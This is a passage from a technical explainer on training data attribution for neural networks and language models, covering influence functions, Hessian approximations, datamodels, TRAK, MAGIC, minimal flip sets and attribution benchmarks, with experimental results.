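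Removing one of $n$ numbers shifts their mean, and the estimate gives $(n-1)/n$ of the true shift. That is 75% for four numbers and 99.9% for a thousand, so the error hardly matters for one sentence among millions. It does matter when experimenters remove a large share of the data. For example, if they remove half the numbers, adding up the individual estimates gives only half the true shift.

### Approximating the Hessian

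The models that Dai and colleagues studied have 67 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Yet each model's Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, or about 4.5 quadrillion entries. Storing it at four bytes per entry would take 18 petabytes, and inverting it would be even harder.

Koh and Liang avoided writing out the matrix. Computing a score requires only the vector $H^{-1}\nabla b$, which an iterative solver can find from products of the Hessian with other vectors. Each product takes about as much compute as a gradient. The same vector can be used for every training example, and each example's score is then a single dot product with it. Researchers working on language models usually replace the Hessian with a simpler matrix.

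The crudest replacement is gradient similarity (GradSim), the shortcut that went wrong on the handwritten digits. It ignores curvature and scores an example highly if the example's gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the behaviour measure.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) presents TrackStar, a method that compresses each gradient into a much shorter vector. It then estimates curvature from the gradients themselves and gives less weight to directions in which many examples have large gradients. This takes a single pass over the data. The method is efficient enough to score every passage in a training set of 160 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters.

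EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues used on their largest models, works layer by layer. The gradient for a layer's weights is a product of the signals entering the layer and the error signals coming back to it. EK-FAC treats the two as statistically independent, which lets it replace one huge matrix per layer with two much smaller ones. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, a matrix of 348 billion entries becomes two of about 590,000 entries each. The "E" refers to a step missing from plain K-FAC, a further pass over the data that corrects the amount of curvature along the main directions.

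Most recent work also divides each score by the size of the example's gradient, because otherwise a few unusual examples with very large gradients would top every list.

### What the estimate measures in a neural network

The derivation assumed that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. Neither holds for neural networks. Many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, so the loss has flat directions and the Hessian has no inverse. Training also usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. Grosse and colleagues combined damping with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a version of the Hessian that never has negative curvature.

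Koh and Liang's checks hinted at what these repairs would do. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, they retrained without each of the 500 most influential images, and the actual changes closely matched the predictions. When they repeated the test with a neural network, they continued training from the finished weights, which is a warm start. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, studied why the estimates match retraining from scratch so poorly, using tasks that ranged from regression to language modelling. Most of the mismatch came from three sources:

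- Retraining from scratch can end in a different valley of the loss, while the estimate describes a move from the present one.
- Damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving far from the present weights.
- When training stopped early, retraining without an example also gives the network more practice on everything else.

The first-order error and the error in inverting the matrix were at least ten times smaller in most networks, so the gap between 2.5 and 2 is not the main problem when one example is removed from the training data.

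Bae and colleagues concluded that the estimates answer a different question accurately. They called the answer the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the finished weights $\theta^{s}$ and finds the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i(\theta,\theta^{s})\;-\;\epsilon L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^{s}\rVert^2 .$$

The first term penalises changes in the network's outputs on the training data. The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far the output on example $i$ has moved. For squared error, it is half the squared difference between the old and new outputs. The second term rewards a higher loss on $z$, and the third keeps the weights close to where they were. When $\epsilon=0$, the trained weights are the best solution, whether or not training had converged. The estimate therefore describes how the model would change if it had to do worse on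 $z$ while changing its other outputs and its weights as little as possible.

This question is better for some purposes because the response stays close to the model under investigation. But the response can't show what the model would have become if it had never seen the example, because the example has already affected the finished weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes the original formula as performing poorly in practice and presents Bae's version as the way to drop that formula's unrealistic assumptions.

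Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, found another route to the formula. Follow a training run step by step and keep track of $r$, the shift in the weights that leaving out $z$ would have caused so far. Averaged over batches, and with steady curvature, each step updates it to

$$r\leftarrow(I-\eta H)\,r+\frac{\eta}{n}\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

The last term adds the effect of one more step without $z$. The factor $(I-\eta H)$ shrinks the earlier shifts because training on the rest of the data moves the weights back, fastest in directions of high curvature. These two effects balance when $Hr=\nabla L(z,\theta)/n$, which is the influence function's prediction for removal. For the four numbers, $r$ settles at $-1.5$. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved, under some assumptions, that influence functions approximate this step-by-step calculation after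 long training, even when the loss has many minima. The full calculation tends to be more accurate than influence functions, but it takes much more computation.

They also argued that the prediction should be a distribution. Because random seeds differ between runs, training on a dataset draws one model at random from the many it could produce, and changing the data changes the whole distribution. In a small regression task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. An experimenter who compared only averages would have missed this added variation.

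### Sampling weights instead of inverting a matrix

The Hessian describes the loss at one point. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, look instead at a cloud of weight settings around the trained model. In this cloud, a setting $\theta$ has a probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2\Big).$$

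Settings that fit the training data well are likely, and the term with $\gamma$ keeps the cloud near the trained weights. The behaviour is now the average of $b$ over the cloud. Extra weight on an example $z$ makes settings with a high loss on $z$ less likely, and differentiating the average with respect to that weight gives

$$-\big(\mathbb{E}[b\,L_z]-\mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[L_z]\big)=-\mathrm{Cov}(b,L_z),$$

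where $L_z$ is the loss on $z$. If the settings that do better on $z$ also tend to have a higher $b$, then $z$ supports the behaviour. The covariance takes the place of the inverse Hessian.

The two methods agree on the four-number example. Without the $\gamma$ term, the cloud is a bell curve centred on 4 with a variance of $1/4$. With $\theta=4+u$, the loss on 10 is $\tfrac12(6-u)^2=18-6u+\tfrac12u^2$. Its covariance with $\theta$ is $-6\times\tfrac14=-1.5$, since the $u^2$ term contributes nothing by symmetry. The average therefore rises by 1.5 per unit of weight on the 10, so the predicted average without the 10 is $4-1.5=2.5$. Sampling can cope with flat and irregular valleys where the Hessian has no inverse, but it makes the same first-order error because its result is still a rate of change at the present data.

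Kreer and colleagues sample from the cloud by running ordinary training steps from the finished weights, with added random noise and a pull back towards those weights. As they do this, they record the loss on each example of interest, and in language models they can record it for each token separately. In Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, the method linked "She" with its French translation "elle", and "3" with "three".

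Kreer and colleagues tested the predictions by retraining small image classifiers on many random subsets of the data. The Bayesian scores predicted the results about as well as EK-FAC, and both did better than gradient similarity. In a fine-tuning test on Pythia-14M, the Bayesian scores did worse than EK-FAC, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling well in language models. EK-FAC was about five times faster on the image classifiers, which have around 2 million parameters, but the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster on the largest Pythia models, though only for a job with 400 training sequences and 18 queries. Those models were too large for Kreer and colleagues to retrain, so the evidence that the Bayesian method is accurate comes from the small image classifiers.

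### From single examples to the whole data distribution

The covariance formula also applies to data changes that involve more than a single example, and to behaviour measures other than an output. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) shift the whole data distribution and measure the response in one part of the network. They call this response a susceptibility, after the physical quantity that measures how strongly a material responds to an outside field.

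Let the training data become a mixture, with a share $1-h$ from the original distribution and a share $h$ from another, such as computer code. As $h$ grows from zero, the average loss $L$ changes at the rate $L'-L$, where $L'$ is the average loss on the new material. For the measure, they choose a component $C$ and hold all other weights fixed. The quantity $\phi_C$ is the amount by which the model's loss rises as the component's own weights vary. Up to a constant, the susceptibility is then

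$$\chi=-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C,\;L'-L).$$

The new material can be as small as one token in one context. After the component's average is subtracted, a negative value indicates that changes to the component that harm the model overall also make this token less probable, so the component helps predict the token. A positive value indicates that the component hinders that prediction.

Baker and colleagues computed these values for a language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, the units that let a model draw on earlier parts of a text. This produced a large table with a row for each token and a column for each head. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table, and found three patterns they could interpret.

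| Main contrast in the text | Share of variation, first layer | Share of variation, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Word endings against word starts | 95.3% | 99.1% |
| Word endings against repeated sequences | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Closing brackets against other tokens | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The second pattern, the most informative, divided the heads into two groups, one of which was exactly the set that earlier work had identified as the model's induction circuit. This circuit continues repeated sequences. If "the cat" has appeared before, it raises the probability of "cat" after the next "the". The pattern accounts for under 2% of the variation, but the division reappeared in all four training runs that Baker and colleagues examined, so it is unlikely to be seed noise. The match for brackets was looser. In both cases the researchers already knew which heads to look for from experiments that switched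 heads off, so they were recovering known structure.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to Pythia-14M without such a guide. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and grouped those that produced similar responses into 510 clusters. The clusters reflected a token's function more than its identity. Asterisks used for multiplication fell into different clusters from those marking italics, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" shared a cluster when they followed a subject.

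As a check, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many rarely active parts. They found a matching feature for 50.8% of the clusters, though the features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M. The clusters also remained coherent when the researchers recomputed the responses in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. However, clustering the larger models' responses from scratch produced only 241 to 358 clusters. This may reflect poorer sampling, since one would expect larger models to respond to more patterns.

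### Choosing data to produce a structure

A table of susceptibilities that predicts how a data change alters a network's components can also be used in reverse, to find a data change that would produce a desired response. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) write the forward prediction as $d\mu=\chi\,dh$, where $\chi$ is the table, $dh$ lists the changes in the training examples' weights, and $d\mu$ lists the components' responses. The smallest data change that produces a chosen response is $dh=\chi^{\dagger}d\mu$, where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a table that isn't square.

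They first tried to control the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. They found the tokens most strongly tied to it, multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four new models with each setting. With a loss weight of 0, the circuit almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, it formed earlier than usual. Models trained with the normal loss weight of 1 typically had one induction head, and those trained with a weight of 4 often had three.

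Their other experiment resembles the red squares and blue circles. Small transformers learned to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training set left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could therefore score perfectly by checking the nesting or by counting. The omitted strings test which rule it learned, and the original models got 31% of them right on average.

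Wang and Murfet added only strings on which both rules give the same answer, rather than conflicting cases like the blue squares. Their method relies on a theory of Bayesian learning in which learning favours the rule that leaves the weights more slack when several rules fit the data equally well. They used susceptibilities to find strings that would reduce the slack of one rule more than the other. Some of these strings were correctly nested except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end, which should make the nesting rule less favoured. After training with more of these strings, all 100 new models learned the counting rule, and average accuracy on the omitted strings fell to 0.4%.

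A second kind of string was meant to work against the counting rule. It shifted the models towards nesting and raised average accuracy to 49.7%, but not for the planned reason. Measurements showed that these strings had given both rules more slack, especially the nesting rule. Wang and Murfet suggest that the linear approximation may have broken down because they used a formula for tiny changes to make a sizeable change to the data. The estimate for the four numbers fell short for the same reason, but at least its direction was correct.

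The approach also works outside language. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to generate grids in which a connected path of occupied cells runs from bottom to top. Susceptibilities indicated that the model would learn the path rule more easily from sparsely filled grids. When they retrained with more of those grids, the model learned the rule faster, and when they retrained with more of the densely filled grids, it learned more slowly.

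### Testing the scores on known data

Most uses of influence scores are less ambitious. A researcher reads the top-ranked examples and infers what the model relied on. That inference is safe only if those examples rank highly because of the property in question. To test this, Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that carry a given property, either a grammatical pattern or a fact. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences had the property.

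Each test item paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and training sentences were ranked by the difference in their influence on the two. In the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the best method reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars" (against "There are all cars"). It reached at most 51% for question word order and for words like "anymore" that need a negative, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". The best result for facts was 35%, or 26% in a model trained on Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts, while gradient similarity was the weakest throughout.

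An ordinary keyword search scored 100% on reflexives. The correct and incorrect sentences differ only in a word like "himself", so a search for the difference finds training sentences that contain that word. The search also matched the best influence method on question word order, but did worse than it on the rest. Someone who only wants training sentences that contain a particular word doesn't need influence functions.

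A low score in this test doesn't necessarily mean the method failed, because a sentence can affect a behaviour without having the property the experimenters defined. Many of the misses were related to the target. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 19% of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned both of the things the fact connects, and 66% mentioned only one, such as Paris without France. Some of the sentences that mentioned only one may still affect the model's answer, since a model can guess "Paris" partly because the name is common. Other top sentences look like products of the method. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to dividing scores by the size of the gradient, which favours very short texts.

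High precision also needs careful interpretation. Filtering made the least difference in the larger models for the pattern with the 86% result, perhaps because some examples escaped the filter. For facts, filtering lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, so the test depends on the minority of facts that the filtered model failed to learn. Sindlinger and colleagues trained with only one seed. For reflexives and words like "anymore", the ranking worked well only when the incorrect sentence was available for comparison, and a researcher studying an ordinary chatbot answer usually doesn't have one.

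Retraining can show whether such misses matter. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, removing the top-ranked sentences that lacked the tested pattern did more harm than removing random ones. Sentences with the pattern made up a median of 5.7% of the top 60,000, and at most 34.1% for any rule. These results would score poorly on Sindlinger's measure, even though the sentences without the pattern clearly affected what the models learned.

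Dai and colleagues also compared influence scores with keyword search among the sentences that lacked the pattern. Removing the sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test did less damage than removing the most influential ones. Keyword search can therefore find sentences with a given word perfectly and still be worse than influence scores at finding the sentences a model learned from. The influential sentences resembled the tests mainly in structure. In the 11 cases where a comparison was possible, they met more of the structural conditions that define a pattern than random sentences did, by a median factor of 4.7. They were only 15% to 33% closer to the tests in vocabulary than random sentences were.

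Related rules also shared more of their influential sentences. Two rules from the same grammatical category shared 11.7% of their top sentences on average, compared with 5.8% for two rules from different categories. Grouping the rules by this overlap recovered three of the five categories that linguists had assigned them to, including subject-verb agreement, though the method used no information about the categories.

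These results support the ranking of sentences more than the scores, because Dai and colleagues did not show that a score predicts how much accuracy will fall. The removals did reveal a weakness that was not visible in the benchmark results. The original models scored 82% on the test of "only" and "ever", which suggests that they had learned the rule well. But removing the 60,000 indirect sentences most influential for that test lowered accuracy by 42 points more than a random removal did.

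## Dividing an effect among many training examples

When Dai and colleagues removed 60,000 sentences and retrained, they measured the combined effect on accuracy. The loss didn't show how much each sentence had contributed, or whether removing a tenth of them would have done the same damage. There are too many possible removals to test them all. A training set of 25,000 examples allows 25,000 single removals, about 312 million removals of a pair, and $2^{25{,}000}$ different subsets to train on, a number with 7,526 digits. Single removals can also be a poor guide to the effects of larger ones.

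### When either example is enough, and when both are needed

Suppose a model correctly names the capital of an invented country, and only two training examples, A and B, are relevant to the answer. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if a model trained on the set $S$ gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't.

If A and B both state the capital, the model can learn it from either one. Each leave-one-out effect is therefore zero, although removing both examples eliminates the behaviour. If instead A says the capital is the country's largest city and B names the largest city, the model needs both, so removing either one eliminates the behaviour. Each leave-one-out effect is then 1, and the two add up to twice the effect of removing both.

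| Training data | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0 | 0 |
| Only A, or only B | 1 | 0 |
| Both A and B | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out effect of each | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value in the last row comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of cooperation. Add the examples to the training set one at a time in a random order, and note how much the behaviour changes when each one arrives. An example's Shapley value is its average change over all $n!$ orders:

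$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(P_i\cup\{i\})-v(P_i)\big],$$

where $P_i$ is the set of examples that came before $i$. If either example is enough, A adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its value is one half. If both are needed, A adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, which also averages one half. Unlike leave-one-out effects, Shapley values always add up to the effect of the whole set.

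Shapley values are the same whether either of two training examples, A and B, is enough to produce a behaviour or both are needed. They would also be the same if each example added half of the behaviour. But a developer who wants to remove the behaviour has to remove both examples in the first case and only one in the second. The interaction, $v(\{A,B\})-v(\{A\})-v(\{B\})+v(\varnothing)$, distinguishes these cases. It is $-1$ when either example is enough, $+1$ when both are needed and 0 when the effects add. Measuring it takes four training runs for one pair, however, and larger groups can interact as well.

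### Fitting a formula to many retrained models

Since nobody can train on every subset, one option is to sample. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained image classifiers on random subsets of a training set and recorded each classifier's output on a given test image. They then fitted a linear function that predicts this output from which examples the subset contained:

$$g(S)=\theta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i.$$

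The weight $\theta_i$ estimates how much the output changes, on average, when example $i$ is in the training set. The output here is the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class. The researchers expected only a few training images to matter for each test image, so they added a penalty on the sizes of the weights, which sets most weights to zero.

The researchers trained 300,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 small training photos. This was feasible because each model took 17 seconds to train and the same models could be reused for every test image. With other subset sizes and a second dataset, the total came to about four million networks. The fitted functions predicted the average output of models trained on new random subsets with a correlation above 0.99. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images chosen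 with the help of these functions, or 0.4% of the data, made the models misclassify the test image. When the researchers gave the chosen images wrong labels instead, 35 were enough.

A linear function has no term for interactions, which leads to errors in the example of the capital. In random halves of a large dataset, the four combinations of A and B are about equally common. The best linear fit is then $\tfrac14+\tfrac12A+\tfrac12B$ if either example is enough and $-\tfrac14+\tfrac12A+\tfrac12B$ if both are needed, where A and B are 1 when present and 0 when absent. As with the Shapley value, both examples get a weight of one half in both cases. The formula therefore predicts that removing A eliminates half of the behaviour, but removing A while B remains has no effect if either example is enough and eliminates the behaviour entirely if both are needed.

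Larger groups of interchangeable examples cause larger errors. If any one of ten examples is enough to produce the behaviour, a random half of the data lacks all ten about once in 1,024 draws. Each example then gets a weight of 1/512, so the formula predicts that removing all ten would reduce the behaviour by about 2%, but removing them would actually eliminate it. If the models are instead trained on random tenths of the data, each weight is $0.9^9$, or about 0.39, and the formula predicts almost four times the true effect. An example's weight therefore depends partly on how much data the experimenter left out. Ilyas and colleagues used subsets of 10%, 20%, 50% and 75%, and found that the most useful size varied with the setting. Their predictions also correlated with the results for other kinds of subset, so large groups of interchangeable images probably weren't a big problem in their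 data.

Researchers now use random subsets to test other attribution methods too. To compute the linear datamodeling score, they retrain on a number of random subsets and predict the behaviour for each one by adding up the attribution scores of the examples it contains. They then calculate the rank correlation between predicted and actual behaviour across the subsets, and average it over many test cases. A perfect ordering scores 1. The score ignores the size of the predicted effects, so a method whose predictions are all ten times too small can still score 1. It also hardly tests for redundancy. If each subset omits a random 1% of the data, the chance that it omits all ten of those interchangeable examples is about one in $10^{20}$. The score also takes a lot of computation, since it requires hundreds of retrained models according to *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark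 of attribution methods for language models.

### Getting by with fewer training runs

*TRAK* (2023) replaced most of the retraining with an approximation. For each training example, let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the training target. The log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, change roughly in proportion to small changes in the weights. Close to its trained weights, the network therefore behaves like logistic regression, a simple classifier for which influence scores are easy to calculate, with the gradient of the log-odds as the input. TRAK compresses each gradient into a few thousand numbers by random projection. With $\phi_z$ as the compressed gradient of training example $z$, $\phi_q$ as that of the test question and $\Phi$ as the table of all the training gradients, the score is

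$$\tau(z,q)=\phi_q^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_z\,(1-p_z).$$

The last factor gives little weight to examples that the model already predicts well. The original method averaged over about ten models trained on random subsets, while a datamodel uses hundreds of thousands. The method's accuracy depends on how well the linear approximation fits the network.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) instead calculated the influence exactly in *MAGIC*. A training run is a long chain of arithmetic steps, so the final behaviour can be differentiated with respect to the multiplier on each example's loss. Working backwards from the finished model, the calculation adds up the multiplier's effects on the final behaviour through every training step whose batch contains the example. One such calculation gives the influence of all the training examples on one behaviour measure. It needs no Hessian and doesn't assume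 that training reached a minimum. It does require training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the multipliers must not make the derivative jump. Many standard training procedures have to be modified to meet this condition.

Ilyas and Engstrom also fixed the initial weights and the order of the data. This removes seed noise, so they were predicting how one particular model would have turned out. When they dropped a random 1% of CIFAR-10, their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

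These results largely solve the problem of estimating the effect of a small, random removal, but not the problem of redundancy, because even an exact derivative gives only a first-order estimate. If A and B each teach the capital well enough, giving slightly less weight to either changes almost nothing, so both scores are close to zero. The predicted effect of removing both is the sum of their scores, so it is also close to zero.

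### The smallest set that flips a prediction

Another approach is to look for the smallest set of examples whose removal would change the answer, without dividing the effect among them. Unlike the Shapley value, the size of this set distinguishes the case where either A or B is enough to produce the answer from the case where both are needed. The set has two members in the first case and one in the second.

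Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, searched for such sets in text classifiers with two classes. Their basic algorithm has three steps:

1. Use influence functions to estimate how much removing each training example would change the predicted probability.
2. Sort the examples, starting with those that most strongly support the current prediction.
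3. Go down the list, adding up the estimated changes, until the total would push the probability across the threshold between the classes.

If the list runs out first, the search fails. An improved version then estimates the model without the chosen examples, recalculates their influence, and looks for a smaller set among them. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking, which took 2.3 passes on average.

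In one case, the classifier mistook a favourable film review that mentioned sex, drugs and show tunes for a negative one. The algorithm found that removing a single training example, a negative review with similar vocabulary, would have reversed the prediction. Yang, Jain and Wallace suggest that people could use such sets to contest automated decisions, for instance by arguing that the deciding example is irrelevant to their case. Some high-confidence predictions also depended on a small set, so the size of the set adds information beyond the classifier's confidence.

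Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, looked for examples to relabel rather than remove. Relabeling usually takes fewer examples, because changing a label takes away evidence for one class and adds evidence for the other. On a hate speech dataset, the average set to relabel had 49 examples, compared with 412 for the improved removal algorithm. Both teams retrained their classifiers to check the results. The table shows, for classifiers based on word counts, the percentage of test texts for which each algorithm found a set and the percentage for which retraining confirmed the flip.

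| Dataset | Removal: set found | Removal: flip confirmed | Relabelling: set found | Relabelling: flip confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 78% | 78% | 100% | 72% |
| Student essays | 12% | 11% | 77% | 40% |
| Hate speech | 67% | 60% | 99% | 87% |
| Tweets | 99% | 91% | 100% | 75% |

Across all the datasets and classifiers in the relabelling paper, retraining confirmed a flip for between 39% and 87% of test cases. These results don't support the abstract's claim that changing fewer than 2% of the labels can always flip a prediction. Some flips probably failed because of the first-order error, which grows with the size of the change to the data. Searching harder for a small set also makes a flip less likely to be confirmed. On the tweets, the improved removal algorithm cut the average set from 345 examples to 177, but the share of confirmed flips fell from 98% to 91%.

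Relabelling sets can still help explain errors. Yang, Xu and Yu gave loan applicants an arbitrary tag, X or Y, and mislabelled 90% of the creditworthy applicants with tag X as defaulters. They then examined the sets for applicants the resulting classifier misclassified. The mislabelled examples made up 60% of the sets for applicants with tag X, but only 23% for those with tag Y. This correctly pointed to the corrupted labels as the main source of the errors for applicants with tag X.

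Both teams tested only logistic regression, where influence estimates are most reliable. Even there, the search finds a small set without proving that it is the smallest, and several different sets may flip the same prediction. If a prediction needs both training examples A and B, removing either one flips it, so there is no more reason to blame A than B. If either example is enough, both have influence scores close to zero, so an algorithm that starts from those scores would probably miss them.

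### How the methods fare on language models

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested how redundancy affects attribution scores. They invented 50 functions that each return a fixed value, and had a language model write between 1 and 50 differently worded documents about each function. They fine-tuned a different model, Qwen3.5-4B (4 billion parameters), on these documents. Since the functions exist nowhere else, the documents are the only possible source of the model's answers. If there are $N$ documents about a function, a perfect attribution method would rank exactly those $N$ documents highest for a question about it.

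TRAK ranked the right document first for 88% of the questions when each function had one document. With 50 documents per function, only 7% of TRAK's top 50 documents were right, compared with 2% for a random ranking. EK-FAC's score fell from 70% to 45%. An ordinary keyword search scored 100% in both cases, because the questions and the documents contain the function's name.

Redundancy may not be the only cause of this decline. Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps at about 1,000, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per function and only 4 times when there were 50. Two changes to the scoring recovered almost all of the necessary information, so it was still in the gradients. With the usual loss, the gradient for a token that the model predicts with probability $p$ is $(1-p)$ times the gradient of its log-odds (apart from the sign). A token predicted with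 99% probability therefore counts for a hundredth as much as it otherwise would, even if it states the fact. Averaging over the whole document dilutes it further. Yu and colleagues used the log-odds instead and averaged only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. EK-FAC and even plain gradient similarity then found at least 99% of the right documents, however many there were. On a harder task, where the model learned rules for sorting objects by one of their properties, EK-FAC improved only from 19% to 55%.

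Yu and colleagues also used retraining to find out which examples a model depends on. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, on 1.56 million examples from a benchmark that labels which examples state which fact. They picked 50 facts that the model had learned during fine-tuning, removed 11,522 examples chosen in various ways, and retrained. Models retrained without any removals answered 86% of the questions correctly. The table shows by how many percentage points each removal lowered that figure. "Revised" methods use log-odds and, except for TRAK, only the top ten tokens. Related facts are other facts of the same type.

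| How the examples were chosen | Drop on the 50 facts | Share of labelled examples removed | Drop on related facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled examples | 9 | 100% | 1 |
| Keyword search | 15 | 76% | 2 |
| Gradient similarity, original | 7 | 8% | 3 |
| Gradient similarity, revised | 23 | 18% | 8 |
| TRAK, original | 8 | 13% | 4 |
| TRAK, revised | 40 | 24% | 12 |
| EK-FAC, original | 30 | 17% | 11 |
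| EK-FAC, revised | 46 | 28% | 14 |

Removing every example labelled as stating one of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Removing the examples ranked highest by the revised EK-FAC method lowered it by 46, though these included barely a quarter of the labelled examples. The 9-point drop fits the small loss of accuracy that Sindlinger and colleagues saw after filtering out facts. A model can evidently often answer without the direct statements, perhaps by piecing the answer together from other examples. Yu and colleagues note that some of the top-ranked examples teach the usual pattern of answers for a type of fact, such as which answers are common. This would explain why accuracy on related facts also fell, though only about a third as much. They didn't test removing random examples, but accuracy on unrelated facts changed by at most 4 points, so general damage to the model can't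 explain the large drops.

Jiao and colleagues also found that keyword search can find more supporting examples than gradient methods do, even when removing its top-ranked examples has less effect on the model's answers. On a sample from the same benchmark, keyword search found 87% of the supporting examples for Llama 3.1 8B, while the best gradient method found 26%. But after they removed each method's ten top-ranked examples and retrained, the model still answered correctly in 39% of cases with keyword search and 29% with LESS, a method based on gradient similarity.

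They then built a test in which keywords help less. They taught models false facts by consistently swapping names in the training data, such as Canada for Italy, and removed the ten top-ranked examples for each swapped name. After retraining, Llama 3.1 8B still gave the false answer to 1% of the test questions when the examples were ranked by gradient similarity, and to 27% when they were ranked by keyword search. Jiao and colleagues had selected only questions to which the original model always gave the false answer, so some of the fall from 100% would have happened after any retraining. Yu and colleagues measured this effect in their own experiment, where models retrained on the full data lost 14% of the answers that the original had got right. The gap between the two methods is better evidence than the size of either fall, since both methods benefit from the selection.

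The benchmark's test on harmful answers is harder to interpret. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations, fine-tuned models on the mixture, and removed the 30 examples that each method ranked as most likely to be unsafe. On one set of harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave fully harmful answers 41% of the time when trained on the whole mixture and 23% of the time when trained without the 30 examples that LESS chose. But a model trained without any of the 97 unsafe examples gave such answers 32% of the time, so removing at most 30 of them apparently worked better than removing them all. On another set of requests, the rate rose from 60% to 74% when the removed examples were chosen by a method that compares the model's internal activity. Differences like these probably come largely from seed noise. Jiao and colleagues averaged over five rounds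 of answers rather than over repeated training runs, and they did not compare the methods with removing examples at random.

No method was best on every task in the benchmark, and simple alternatives often did as well or better. When Jiao and colleagues added refusals of harmful requests to the training data, the attribution methods often flagged these safe examples as unsafe, while the best classifiers built to detect harmful text were hardly affected. When pretraining data was chosen with a classifier that rates how educational a text is, the average test score was 50.6, compared with 50.3 for gradient similarity and 49.8 for random choice. Gradient similarity also took about ten times as much computation as the classifier.

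## When each training target teaches many things at once

When researchers relabelled film reviews and tweets to flip a classifier's prediction, each training target was one of two labels, so there was only one way to change it. A written answer can be changed in far more ways. With a 200-token answer and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, replacing one token gives 200 × 49,999 different answers, or about 10 million, and replacing two gives about 50 trillion. Most of these are nonsense, but some single-token changes, such as deleting a "not" or swapping one name for another, alter what the answer teaches.

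A single training answer teaches several things at once. Suppose a user asks for a login page and the training answer is working code with a security hole and no warning. The answer has content (how to build a login page), a tone (curt) and a format (code without comments). It also implies an intent to do harm, which is usually why people knowingly hide flaws in a stranger's software. Training on this example makes all four more probable, and deleting it removes its effect on all four together.

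Influence scores have the same limitation. The loss on an answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so the score of a 200-token answer is the sum of 200 token scores. If an answer begins with "I can't help with that" and then helps anyway, its opening may make refusals more likely and the rest may make them less likely. The total could be close to zero, like the score of an answer that has nothing to do with refusals. Scoring each token separately would reveal the conflict, but a tone or an intent usually isn't located in any one token.

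### Treating properties as experimental factors

An experimenter can instead vary the properties of the answers directly. They first list properties that an answer can have or lack, such as a warm tone, bullet points or a closing warning, and then rewrite the training answers to have some of these properties and lack the others. Ten such properties give $2^{10}$, or 1,024, versions of the training set, and each version needs its own training run.

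A fractional factorial design uses a small, balanced selection of the versions. With 16 runs, each of the ten properties can be present in eight runs and absent in the other eight, and any two properties can occur in all four combinations equally often. The main effect of a property is the average result of the eight runs with it minus the average of the eight without it. Every run contributes to all ten estimates. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, each main effect has a standard error of

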